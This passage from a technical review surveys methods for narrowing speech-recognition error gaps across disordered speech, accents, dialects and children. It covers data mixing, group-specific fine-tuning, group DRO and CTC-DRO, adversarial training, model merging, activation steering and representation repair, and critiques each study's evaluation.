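Google's Project Euphonia has more reliable transcripts, because people with speech disorders repeated phrases from a screen. Tobin, Tomanek and Venugopalan (2024), in *Towards a Single ASR Model That Generalizes to Disordered Speech*, used about 1,000 hours of these recordings, from 1,246 people with conditions such as Parkinson's disease, cerebral palsy and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). They combined the recordings with about 100,000 hours of other transcribed speech and repeated the supervised training of a two-billion-parameter recogniser. This applies the remedy of mixing in older recordings on a very large scale. The training data excludes the 199 test speakers and their phrases, which ruled out about 18% of the Euphonia recordings.

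The researchers tried five mixing weights for the disordered speech, which set how often it was sampled in training. They kept the other datasets' original weights, then rescaled all the weights to sum to one. If the original weights summed to one, a weight of 0.1 would make disordered speech about 9% of the training utterances, and a weight of 10 would make it about 91%. Speech-language pathologists had rated the severity of each speaker's disorder.

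| Mixing weight | WER, mild | WER, moderate | WER, severe | Absolute gap, severe and mild | Relative gap | WER, typical US English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.7% | 29.5% | 48.1% | 37.4 points | 350% | 13.5% |
| 0.001 | 9.7% | 26.5% | 44.5% | 34.8 points | 359% | 13.5% |
| 0.01 | 8.2% | 21.9% | 35.2% | 27.0 points | 329% | 13.5% |
| 0.1 | 7.3% | 19.6% | 31.3% | 24.0 points | 329% | 13.5% |
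| 1 | 10.3% | 23.1% | 33.8% | 23.5 points | 228% | 13.5% |
| 10 | 15.1% | 29.8% | 42.6% | 27.5 points | 182% | 13.6% |

The best weight was 0.1. The absolute WER gap between severe and mild disorders fell from 37 to 24 points, but the ratio of the two WERs fell only from 4.5 to 4.3, because each severity group lost about a third of its errors. This resembles the near-proportional improvement in Casual Conversations, even though the added speech here came from the worst-served speakers.

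The relative gap was smallest at a weight of 10, but this was because speakers with mild disorders had a higher WER than before the researchers added any disordered speech.

WER on typical speech did not change at the best weight, so the ratio of disordered to typical WER must have fallen by about a third, whatever its initial value. The size of the gap between disordered and typical speech can't be measured from the table, because the two groups were recorded in different settings and said different things. These differences also explain why typical US English can have a higher WER than mildly disordered speech.

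The benefit extended beyond prompted phrases. On spontaneous conversation from 29 people with speech disorders, WER fell by 26%.

### What "64% of the gap" means

Tobin and colleagues also report that their method closed 64% of a gap, which a reader could easily take to be the one between disordered and typical speech. It is the gap between their recogniser and personalised models, each fine-tuned on one person's own recordings. On 1,134 test utterances, the added data lowered the large recogniser's WER from 28.8% to 17.5%, and the personalised models had a WER of 11.3%:

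$$\frac{28.8 - 17.5}{28.8 - 11.3} \approx 0.64$$

The personalised models used an older and much smaller design, with about 140 million parameters. Tobin and colleagues also fine-tuned a single model of that design on everyone's disordered speech, which lowered its WER from 38.2% to 26.4% and closed only 44% of the gap to personalisation. A personalised version of the large recogniser would probably have a WER below 11.3%, which would make the 64% too high as well.

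### Larger gains for the hardest speakers

In a newer study, *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026) found a pattern more favourable to people with severe impairments. They used data from the Speech Accessibility Project, which collects impaired speech and runs public competitions. For the second competition, they fine-tuned Parakeet, an open NVIDIA model with 1.1 billion parameters, only on impaired speech, using about 950 hours of it. The winner of the first competition had a WER of 8.11% (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025, *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge*).

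They grouped 124 new speakers by how many errors Whisper made on their speech, then compared Parakeet before and after fine-tuning. The figures are character error rates on sentences that don't appear in the training data:

| Whisper's character error rate | Speakers | Before | After | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 37 | 2.4% | 1.9% | 20% |
| 5% to 15% | 38 | 5.6% | 4.0% | 27% |
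| 15% to 30% | 23 | 17.0% | 10.9% | 36% |
| 30% or more | 26 | 51.9% | 30.6% | 41% |

Fine-tuning removed a larger share of errors as severity increased, so the gap between the hardest and easiest speakers narrowed. The difference fell from 49.5 to 28.7 percentage points, and the ratio fell from about 22 to 16. The confidence intervals before and after fine-tuning overlap in the mildest group but not in the most severe one.

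Several differences could explain why Tobin and colleagues saw no such trend. Parakeet's error in the mildest group was already 2.4%, and much of what remained may have been noise that no training data could remove. The studies also defined their groups differently. Nguyen and colleagues sorted speakers by the errors of an off-the-shelf recogniser. Unlike a clinician's rating, this puts people in the "very severe" group partly for problems that fine-tuning easily fixes, such as unfamiliar transcription rules. They sorted with Whisper and compared with Parakeet to avoid favouring either model, but the two may share such problems.

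The cost to other speakers is unknown, because Nguyen and colleagues did not test the fine-tuned model on typical speech.

### Known sentences and known speakers

The prompts in the Speech Accessibility Project repeat from one speaker to the next, so Nguyen and colleagues could measure how much this affects the results. They held back some recordings of 300 training speakers and compared four combinations, again by character error rate:

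| Speaker | Sentence | Before fine-tuning | After | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Known | 13.9% | 1.5% | 90% |
| Known | New | 9.3% | 5.0% | 46% |
| New | Known | 16.2% | 2.6% | 84% |
| New | New | 9.9% | 6.4% | 35% |

Whether a sentence was in the fine-tuning data made far more difference than whether the speaker was. The original Parakeet model made more errors on the sentences used in fine-tuning than on the new ones, so they weren't easier to begin with. Many were short commands, however. When Nguyen and colleagues matched the recordings by length, new speakers' error on new sentences was 1.7 times their error on the fine-tuning sentences, down from 2.5 times.

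The improvement would have looked much larger if the test had included sentences from the training data. More than three quarters of the new speakers' recordings used such a sentence. Across all their recordings, fine-tuning removed 56% of the errors in the mildest group and 71% in the most severe, compared with 20% and 41% on new sentences alone.

Holding out speakers is therefore not enough for a fair test. According to *Training Data Augmentation for Dysarthric Automatic Speech Recognition by Text-to-Dysarthric-Speech Synthesis* (2024), the 15 speakers in TORGO, a small corpus of disordered speech, all had the same prompts, and researchers commonly train on all but one speaker and test on the one left out. This test resembles the third row of the table, a new speaker with known sentences.

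*Mići Princ* (Ljubešić, Rupnik and Perinčić, 2024) fine-tuned a large Whisper model on Chakavian, a group of Croatian dialects, using an audiobook of *The Little Prince* in which nearly every character speaks a different local variety. The book contains only 79 minutes of speech. The study kept two chapters for testing, so the text was new to the model, but some of the voices were in the training data and others were not.

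| Character | In the fine-tuning data? | WER before | WER after | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Yes | 39.0% | 14.3% | 63% |
| Little Prince | Yes | 45.3% | 16.6% | 63% |
| Geographer | No | 20.9% | 11.6% | 45% |
| Dilavac | No | 39.6% | 23.7% | 40% |

Fine-tuning on so little speech still removed at least 40% of the word errors for new speakers. The known speakers gained more, perhaps because the model had learned their voices, their local varieties or both. They had no such advantage in character error rate, where Dilavac gained the most of the four speakers, with 72% of errors removed. The result may not carry over to everyday Chakavian because the speakers are actors recorded in a studio. Ljubešić and colleagues also used the test data to choose their training settings, and they did not test whether the model had become worse at standard Croatian.

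### Why other people's speech still helps

Fine-tuning only on the worst-served group's speech can fail even for that group. In *Speech Recognition with LLMs Adapted to Disordered Speech Using Reinforcement Learning*, Nagpal, Venugopalan and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to recognise speech using LibriSpeech, the Euphonia recordings of disordered speech, or mixtures of the two. Models trained on either dataset alone generalised very poorly to the other. The model trained only on disordered speech also had a higher loss on new disordered speech than the models trained on mixtures.

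| Training | WER, disordered speech | WER, LibriSpeech |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech only | 70.9% | 17.1% |
| 30% disordered speech, 70% LibriSpeech | 50.4% | 17.2% |
| The mixture, then disordered speech only | 57.1% | 22.9% |
| The mixture, then reinforcement learning on disordered speech | 41.0% | 20.2% |

Continuing to fine-tune on disordered speech alone raised WER on both LibriSpeech and disordered speech. The rise on LibriSpeech is forgetting, and the rise on disordered speech suggests that the model had fitted its training speakers and phrases too closely. The last row shows the result of using the same recordings for reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own transcripts and receives a reward, in this case a higher reward when WER is lower. This lowered WER for speakers with disorders but still raised it on typical speech.

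The model is a weak recogniser, with a WER of 17% on clean audiobooks, compared with 2% or 3% for a good one. It also represents sound with 1,024 codes that the researchers derived from LibriSpeech alone, so it had to encode disordered speech using categories based on audiobook narration. A better recogniser might gain more from the same data, as the one used by Tobin and colleagues did.

Something similar happens with accents. *PAREDA* (2026), which introduces recordings of research discussions in several accents, compares models fine-tuned on one accent with models fine-tuned on all of them. For the two smallest Whisper models, fine-tuning on a single accent was generally worse, even for speakers with that accent. The smallest model had a WER of 11.9% on Indian English after fine-tuning on all the accents and 12.6% after fine-tuning on Indian English alone. The single-accent sets are smaller,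 so the variance caused by scarce data may outweigh the benefit of the closer match.

### Children and adults

In *Entropy-Aware Domain-Routed Mixture-of-Experts Speech-LLM Framework*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to serve both children and adults with one model. They started with Canary-Qwen, an accurate open model that uses a large language model as its decoder. They kept most of its weights fixed and fine-tuned a small additional set, either one set for everybody or separate sets for different kinds of speech. In the second version, a classifier chooses which sets to use for each recording, and adults get the original weights.

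| Version | Classroom, ages 4–7 | Classroom, ages 8–10 | Classroom, ages 11–15 | Children with a virtual tutor | Adults, audiobooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 25.0% | 14.9% | 13.3% | 9.0% | 1.6% |
| One set for everybody | 20.4% | 12.5% | 11.1% | 9.3% | 2.3% |
| Separate sets | 17.6% | 10.3% | 8.6% | 8.6% | 1.6% |

With one set for everybody, WER fell for the classroom children but rose by 40% for the adults and slightly for the children talking to a virtual tutor. Separate sets avoided both increases and lowered the classroom children's WER further. However, the single set left a smaller relative gap between classroom children and adults, partly because the adults' WER rose. The classroom children's WER was 10 times the adults' before fine-tuning, 6 times with one set and 7 times with separate sets.

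Fine-tuning on separate sets removed 29% of the errors for the youngest children and 35% for the oldest. The absolute gap between them shrank from 11.6 to 9.0 points, but the relative gap grew from 87% to 105%.

How well this would work elsewhere depends on the classifier, which had to tell three corpora apart. The corpora differ in rooms and microphones as well as in the speakers' ages, so the classifier may have learned to recognise recording conditions rather than age. It could then assign an adult in a noisy classroom the weights meant for children.

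Tuning a model separately for each age group may add little once it has been tuned on children's speech as a whole. Li (2026), in *Age-Aware Adapter Tuning for Children's Speech Recognition*, added a small set of weights to a frozen Parakeet model and trained it on 288 hours of children's speech. This cut the children's WER from 23.8% to 12.6%, and longer training brought it to 12.5%. Adding weights for each age group lowered it only to 12.3%. Children aged three and four remained the worst served, though their WER fell from 58.2% to about 37%. For those aged 12 and over, it fell from 41.1% to about 5%, but their recordings are all single words from pronunciation exercises. If different children read the same words, this drop may be another case of a model learning the prompts. Li did not test adults.

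Both risks had already appeared in earlier work on children. *Kid-Whisper* (2023) reports that fine-tuning on children's speech made recognition of adults only about 1% worse. It attributes a large improvement on scripted children's speech mainly to how little the scripts varied.

How well the gains carry over to another corpus of children's speech also depends on the model. Lathouwers and colleagues fine-tuned a large Whisper model on the same children as the medium-sized one, which had done well on JASMIN and badly on DART. The large model's WER fell from 16.9% to 5.5% on JASMIN but rose slightly on DART, from 77.6% to 78.4%. Some children may be in both the training and test data for JASMIN, because the researchers split the corpus by utterance. Fine-tuning did help a Parakeet model on DART, but its WER was still 72.6%, down from 99.9%.

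## Can training be made to favour the worst-served group?

Group-specific fine-tuning changes the recordings a model learns from. A developer can instead keep the same recordings and change the training objective so that errors on the worst-served group count more.

The pooled loss weights each group by its share of the speech, so it can leave a gap between groups even when training and test data match. This can happen even when the shares are equal. Suppose groups A and B each supply half of the speech, and their losses are 2 and 5. A change that lowers A's loss to 1 and raises B's to 5.5 cuts the average from 3.5 to 3.25. Training would favour that change, even though B was already the worse-served group.

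### Group DRO

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the highest group loss instead of the average:

$$\min_{\theta} \max_{g} L_g(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The algorithm gives each group a weight $q_g$ and adjusts it throughout training:

1. Start with equal group weights that add up to one.
2. Draw a batch of utterances and compute the average loss for each group separately.
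3. Multiply each group's weight by $\exp(\eta_q L_g)$, where $\eta_q$ is a small step size, then divide all the weights by their sum. Groups with a high loss gain weight and the others lose it.
4. Update the model's parameters to reduce the weighted loss $\sum_g q_g L_g$.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the next batch.

Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5, their losses are 1 and 3, and $\eta_q$ is 0.1. After one update the weights are 0.45 and 0.55. If the losses stayed the same for ten updates, the weights would be 0.12 and 0.88. The method needs a group label for every training utterance, but no extra speech.

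Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that group DRO alone fails on large neural networks. Such a network can fit its training data perfectly, so every group's training loss approaches zero and group DRO has no worst group to favour. The network can still do badly on new examples from some groups. Stopping training early, or penalising large parameters more strongly, raised accuracy for the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks.

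### Why raw losses mislead for speech

Group DRO relies on higher loss meaning worse recognition, which is often not the case for speech. With a CTC decoder, the loss is the negative logarithm of the correct transcript's probability. That probability is the sum of the probabilities of all possible alignments between the transcript and the audio, each of which is a product with one factor per time step. Longer recordings therefore tend to have higher losses. If one alignment accounts for nearly all of the probability, an utterance of 100 steps with a probability of 0.95 at each step has a loss of 5.1, while one of 300 steps at 0.98 has a loss of 6.1, even though the model assigns a higher probability to every label in the longer one.

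Some groups' speech is harder to transcribe, for example because the recordings are noisy. Such a group may keep the highest loss however much the model trains on it, and its weight in training then grows until the other groups have almost none.

Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025), in *CTC-DRO*, changed the algorithm in two ways to deal with these problems. Each batch contains recordings from a single group with a fixed total duration, about 50 seconds, and the algorithm compares the summed losses of these batches. The update of the group weights also has a new denominator:

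$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g \exp\!\left(\eta_q \dfrac{L_g}{q_g + \alpha}\right)}{\sum_{k} q_k \exp\!\left(\eta_q \dfrac{L_k}{q_k + \alpha}\right)}$$

Under the new rule, a given loss raises a group's weight less if that weight is already high. If two groups' losses stayed at 1 and 3, group DRO would eventually give all the weight to the second group. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the new rule would settle at 20% for the first group and 80% for the second.

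Dividing each loss by the utterance's length, which seems a simpler remedy, increased errors further. In one test, the worst group's character error rate was 60.8% with ordinary training and 86.6% with group DRO. It rose to 91.5% when Bartelds and colleagues divided the losses by audio length, and to 170.7% when they divided by transcript length. They explain that the division also reduces the influence of long utterances, which carry the most information.

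The groups in these experiments are languages, not speakers of one language. Bartelds and colleagues fine-tuned two multilingual encoders, MMS and XLS-R, on sets of six languages. The table gives XLS-R's character error rates for a set with an hour of training speech per language:

| | German | English | Hebrew | Japanese | Russian | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average utterance | 4.8 s | 5.0 s | 10.2 s | 11.5 s | 10.8 s | 11.1 s |
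| Ordinary training | 4.8% | 9.2% | 33.2% | 114.8% | 10.5% | 7.1% |
| Group DRO | 29.1% | 26.8% | 46.1% | 92.9% | 16.5% | 9.3% |
| CTC-DRO | 5.7% | 9.6% | 38.6% | 71.5% | 10.1% | 7.3% |

Group DRO helped Japanese but multiplied the German error rate by six and nearly tripled the English one. These two languages have the shortest utterances and so have low losses, which probably left them with very little weight. CTC-DRO helped Japanese much more and did little harm to German and English, though Hebrew got worse. The ratio of the worst error rate to the best fell from 24 to 13.

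CTC-DRO lowered the worst language's error rate in all 14 combinations of language set, model and amount of data, by up to 47%. Group DRO raised the worst language's error rate in seven of those combinations and the average error rate in all 14.

The smallest of these gains may be due to chance. Bartelds and colleagues repeated the training with four random seeds on the two sets with the smallest gains. On one of them, XLS-R's worst error rate was slightly higher on average with CTC-DRO (34.7%) than without it (33.2%). CTC-DRO also made recognition much worse for some languages in a larger test with 18. With all the available data, XLS-R's highest error rate fell from 95.5% to 72.9%, but the rate for Swati rose from 7.5% to 26.4%.

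*Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ For Speech Representation Learning* (2026) describes another way to stop one group from taking all the weight, which is to add a penalty that grows as the group weights become less equal. It applies group DRO during self-supervised pretraining, which may work better than applying it during fine-tuning if encoders already represent some groups' speech less well before fine-tuning.

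### Fairness objectives on 26 accents

*Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning* tests group DRO on speaker groups. The researchers fine-tuned five sizes of Whisper and two of SeamlessM4T on EdAcc, using labels for 26 accents. They compared plain fine-tuning, which uses the pooled loss, with three other objectives:

- **Group DRO** minimises the loss on the worst-served accent.
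- **Spectral decoupling** penalises large values in the scores that the model converts into probabilities, which discourages overconfidence.
- **Invariant risk minimisation** adds a penalty if rescaling the model's outputs would lower the loss in some setting, such as one accent or recording channel. This encourages the model to rely on cues that work equally well everywhere.

They also tried a weighted sum of the pooled loss and all three objectives. The first table gives the average of the accents' WERs:

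| Average WER | No fine-tuning | Plain | Group DRO | Spectral decoupling | Invariant risk | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large | 58.3% | 26.7% | 33.3% | 35.7% | 38.3% | 24.1% |
| Whisper medium | 61.1% | 31.8% | 38.2% | 40.2% | 42.6% | 28.2% |
| Whisper small | 67.8% | 32.9% | 38.3% | 41.4% | 43.8% | 30.3% |
| Whisper base | 65.5% | 38.7% | 44.3% | 48.9% | 41.4% | 33.7% |
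| Whisper tiny | 96.0% | 48.9% | 51.4% | 57.8% | 55.7% | 41.0% |
| SeamlessM4T large | 65.3% | 29.4% | 28.1% | 26.3% | 32.8% | 27.1% |
| SeamlessM4T medium | 67.2% | 40.5% | 26.8% | 28.3% | 36.3% | 29.0% |

The second gives the absolute gap between the best and worst accents, in percentage points:

| Absolute gap | No fine-tuning | Plain | Group DRO | Spectral decoupling | Invariant risk | Combination |
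|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large | 114.0 | 30.1 | 37.6 | 31.5 | 53.2 | 30.8 |
| Whisper medium | 92.6 | 47.6 | 48.3 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 35.3 |
| Whisper small | 120.5 | 39.4 | 41.9 | 44.3 | 53.2 | 45.1 |
| Whisper base | 103.6 | 47.9 | 43.0 | 57.1 | 59.2 | 59.8 |
| Whisper tiny | 124.0 | 54.1 | 56.9 | 64.0 | 85.1 | 57.8 |
| SeamlessM4T large | 52.7 | 43.3 | 36.0 | 28.5 | 48.6 | 37.6 |
| SeamlessM4T medium | 42.5 | 50.8 | 38.2 | 34.2 | 48.7 | 29.0 |

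Plain fine-tuning produced most of the improvement for Whisper. The combination lowered the average WER further at every size, but left a wider gap than plain fine-tuning at four of the five sizes. Used alone, each of the three objectives gave a higher average WER than plain fine-tuning at every size, and group DRO narrowed the gap only for the base model.

The results for SeamlessM4T are more favourable. Plain fine-tuning widened the medium model's gap from 42.5 to 50.8 points, while the combination narrowed it to 29.0. Group DRO and spectral decoupling each beat plain fine-tuning on both measures at both sizes. The combination generally improved results across accents, except for Urdu and Indian English.

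The researchers do not explain why the two families respond so differently, and the test set may be too small to show that they do. In *The Edinburgh International Accents of English Corpus*, Sanabria, Bogoychev and colleagues (2023) split EdAcc into a development set of 31 conversations and a test set of 30, with no speaker in both. The 30 test conversations, each between two people, include at most 60 speakers, or about two per accent if all 26 accents are present. One person can therefore determine an accent's WER, and the gap depends only on the accents with the highest and lowest WER. The paper gives no confidence intervals.

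It is also unclear what data the models trained on. EdAcc has no training set, and the public copy described on Hugging Face's *EdAcc* page contains only development and test sets. The researchers write that they used the standard splits but do not specify which recordings they used for fine-tuning. The development set would be the natural choice, but they also needed separate validation data to choose their settings, and it is unclear where that came from.

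The WERs before fine-tuning are suspiciously high. Sanabria and colleagues measured 19.7% for a large Whisper model on the same corpus's test set, lower than the later study's 26.7% after plain fine-tuning. The figures aren't fully comparable, because one is an overall WER and the other an average over accents. Sanabria and colleagues also processed the audio in 30-second chunks and ignored laughter and numbers when scoring. Still, a WER of 58.3% before fine-tuning suggests that something other than accents was causing errors.

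Runaway output is the most likely cause, since at least one accent's WER must have been above 100%. Utterances in the public copy average less than eight seconds, so a few invented sentences could greatly increase the WER. The paper doesn't count insertions separately, so this is a guess.

### Removing speaker information

Adversarial training takes a different approach, which is to make the encoder's vectors alike for all groups so that the decoder can treat everyone's speech in the same way. During training, a classifier predicts the speaker's accent or identity from these vectors. The encoder's objective is

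$$L_{\text{ASR}} - \lambda L_{\text{speaker}}$$

where $L_{\text{speaker}}$ is the classifier's loss and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. The minus sign means that the encoder improves when the classifier does worse. As *Best of Both Worlds* (2021) explains, a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the classifier makes this possible in a single training step. It flips the sign of the classifier's gradient before the gradient reaches the encoder, so the same update makes the classifier better at identifying accents and the encoder better at hiding them.

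Domain adversarial training needs accent or speaker labels, but it doesn't need transcripts of the accented recordings. Its gains have been small. In *Domain Adversarial Training for Accented Speech Recognition*, Sun, Yeh and colleagues (2018) tested it on three Mandarin accents without such transcripts. It cut the character error rate by at most 7.45% compared with training on standard Mandarin alone.

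*Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings of self-supervised speech recognition* lists this among five unimpressive results, and its own attempt did no better. One possible reason is that ordinary fine-tuning already removes most speaker information by the encoder's last layer, leaving little for adversarial training to remove. Moving two groups' average vectors closer together also doesn't make either group's vectors more consistent.

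Removing speaker information can also do harm. Lin and colleagues point out that speech carries words, accent and identity in the same signal, so trying to remove one often makes the rest less useful. For example, a recogniser may need to detect a Southern accent to tell "red" from "raid".

### Three methods from autumn 2026

Three newer methods adapt an existing recogniser. *InterCorrect* (Bravo-Bravo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) merges models tuned to different groups. *How to Get the Best and Fairest Performance Out of Your ASR* (Herron, Colagrande and colleagues, 2026) uses activation steering, which adds fixed vectors inside the encoder. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026) repairs the encoder's output with a small extra network. All three require access to the model's internals, so customers of a commercial transcription service couldn't use them.

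| Method | Group labels | Speech needed | Parameters trained | Did any group get worse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model merging | Yes, for 18 subgroups | Only the existing training set | The link between encoder and language model | Unclear, but two gaps widened |
| Activation steering | Not necessarily | Transcribed speech from the target setting | Only the added vectors | None reported |
| Representation repair | Yes | 28,800 synthetic utterances and labelled real speech | The extra network and a new decoder | No accent in EdAcc did |

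Bravo-Bravo and colleagues tested model merging on a system that combined a Whisper encoder with a small language model, training only the link between them. They first trained the link on the whole Fair-Speech training set, then fine-tuned a separate copy for each of 18 subgroups, such as women or the lowest earners, and merged the copies. Simply averaging the copies lowered WER from 7.38% to 6.43%.

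The best version kept only the largest changes in each copy and discarded those that conflicted with the prevailing direction. Bravo-Bravo and colleagues then added corrections for people in two poorly served subgroups at once. WER fell to 5.13%, but the absolute gaps for age and socioeconomic background were wider than before merging. The published WERs for each attribute are averages over its subgroups, so a rise in one subgroup's WER could go unnoticed.

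Bravo-Bravo and colleagues also don't compare the result with a single model trained for longer on everyone's speech. This control is important because every utterance belongs to a subgroup for each of five attributes, so the copies together received a good deal of extra training on the same data.

For activation steering, Herron, Colagrande and colleagues first tried to calculate the vectors by subtracting a poorly served group's average activations from those of a well-served group. On the Sonos voice commands, this lowered the average character error rate by at most 0.07 percentage points. They then learned the vectors from transcribed speech, which worked much better:

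| Model | No steering | Same vectors for everyone | Vectors for 100 clusters of similar voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 7.82% | 5.75% | 5.39% |
| HuBERT, a similar encoder | 5.84% | 4.14% | 3.50% |
| Whisper small | 3.87% | 2.89% | 2.65% |

Using the same vectors for everyone gave 73% to 85% of the improvement, so most of it came from adapting to the corpus. Clusters of similar voices worked better than labels for age, gender or dialect, which is useful because developers rarely have such labels.

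Steering also reduced the standard deviation of the groups' error rates for every attribute and model except age in Whisper. This is weaker evidence of fairness than it may seem, because the standard deviation also falls when every group improves by the same proportion, as roughly happened after fine-tuning on Casual Conversations.

Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, had little success with vectors calculated from group averages or from probes for sex, age and accent. They reran 22 promising settings, and WER fell significantly in nine, but always by less than 0.7 points. A probe may therefore detect a speaker's group from the encoder's vectors using information that has little to do with the group's extra errors.

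Shamsaie and Modarressi report the best result for accents. Their method, ORCA, trains a small network to separate the information in an encoder's vectors into what someone said, whose voice it was and how they expressed it. Most of the training speech is synthetic, with 120 sentences in 24 voices and ten styles, and every voice appears equally often. They applied ORCA to WavLM, a self-supervised encoder, and tested it on EdAcc with a decoder trained on LibriSpeech:

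| | WER, best accent | WER, worst accent | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 16.1% | 28.7% | 12.6 points | 78% |
| After | 14.9% | 23.5% | 8.6 points | 58% |

Recognition improved for every accent and both gaps narrowed, which few of the other methods have achieved. Separating the three kinds of information seems to explain only part of this. The absolute gap still fell to 10.4 points without the penalty that enforces the separation, so over half of the narrowing came from something else in the training.

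That could include exposure to EdAcc itself. Shamsaie and Modarressi trained ORCA partly on samples from their labelled real corpora, which include EdAcc, and they don't say whether they excluded the test speakers. The starting error rates are also surprisingly low. Even the worst accent starts at 28.7%, whereas Sanabria and colleagues measured a WER of 36.1% on the whole EdAcc test set with a wav2vec 2.0 model fine-tuned on LibriSpeech. WavLM is a newer encoder and the scoring may differ, but the result needs replication.

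It also provides little evidence about the recognisers that people use. Shamsaie and Modarressi applied ORCA to Whisper's encoder and narrowed the accent gap in their own measure of how well its vectors represent content. They didn't pass the modified vectors to Whisper's decoder, so its transcripts stayed the same.
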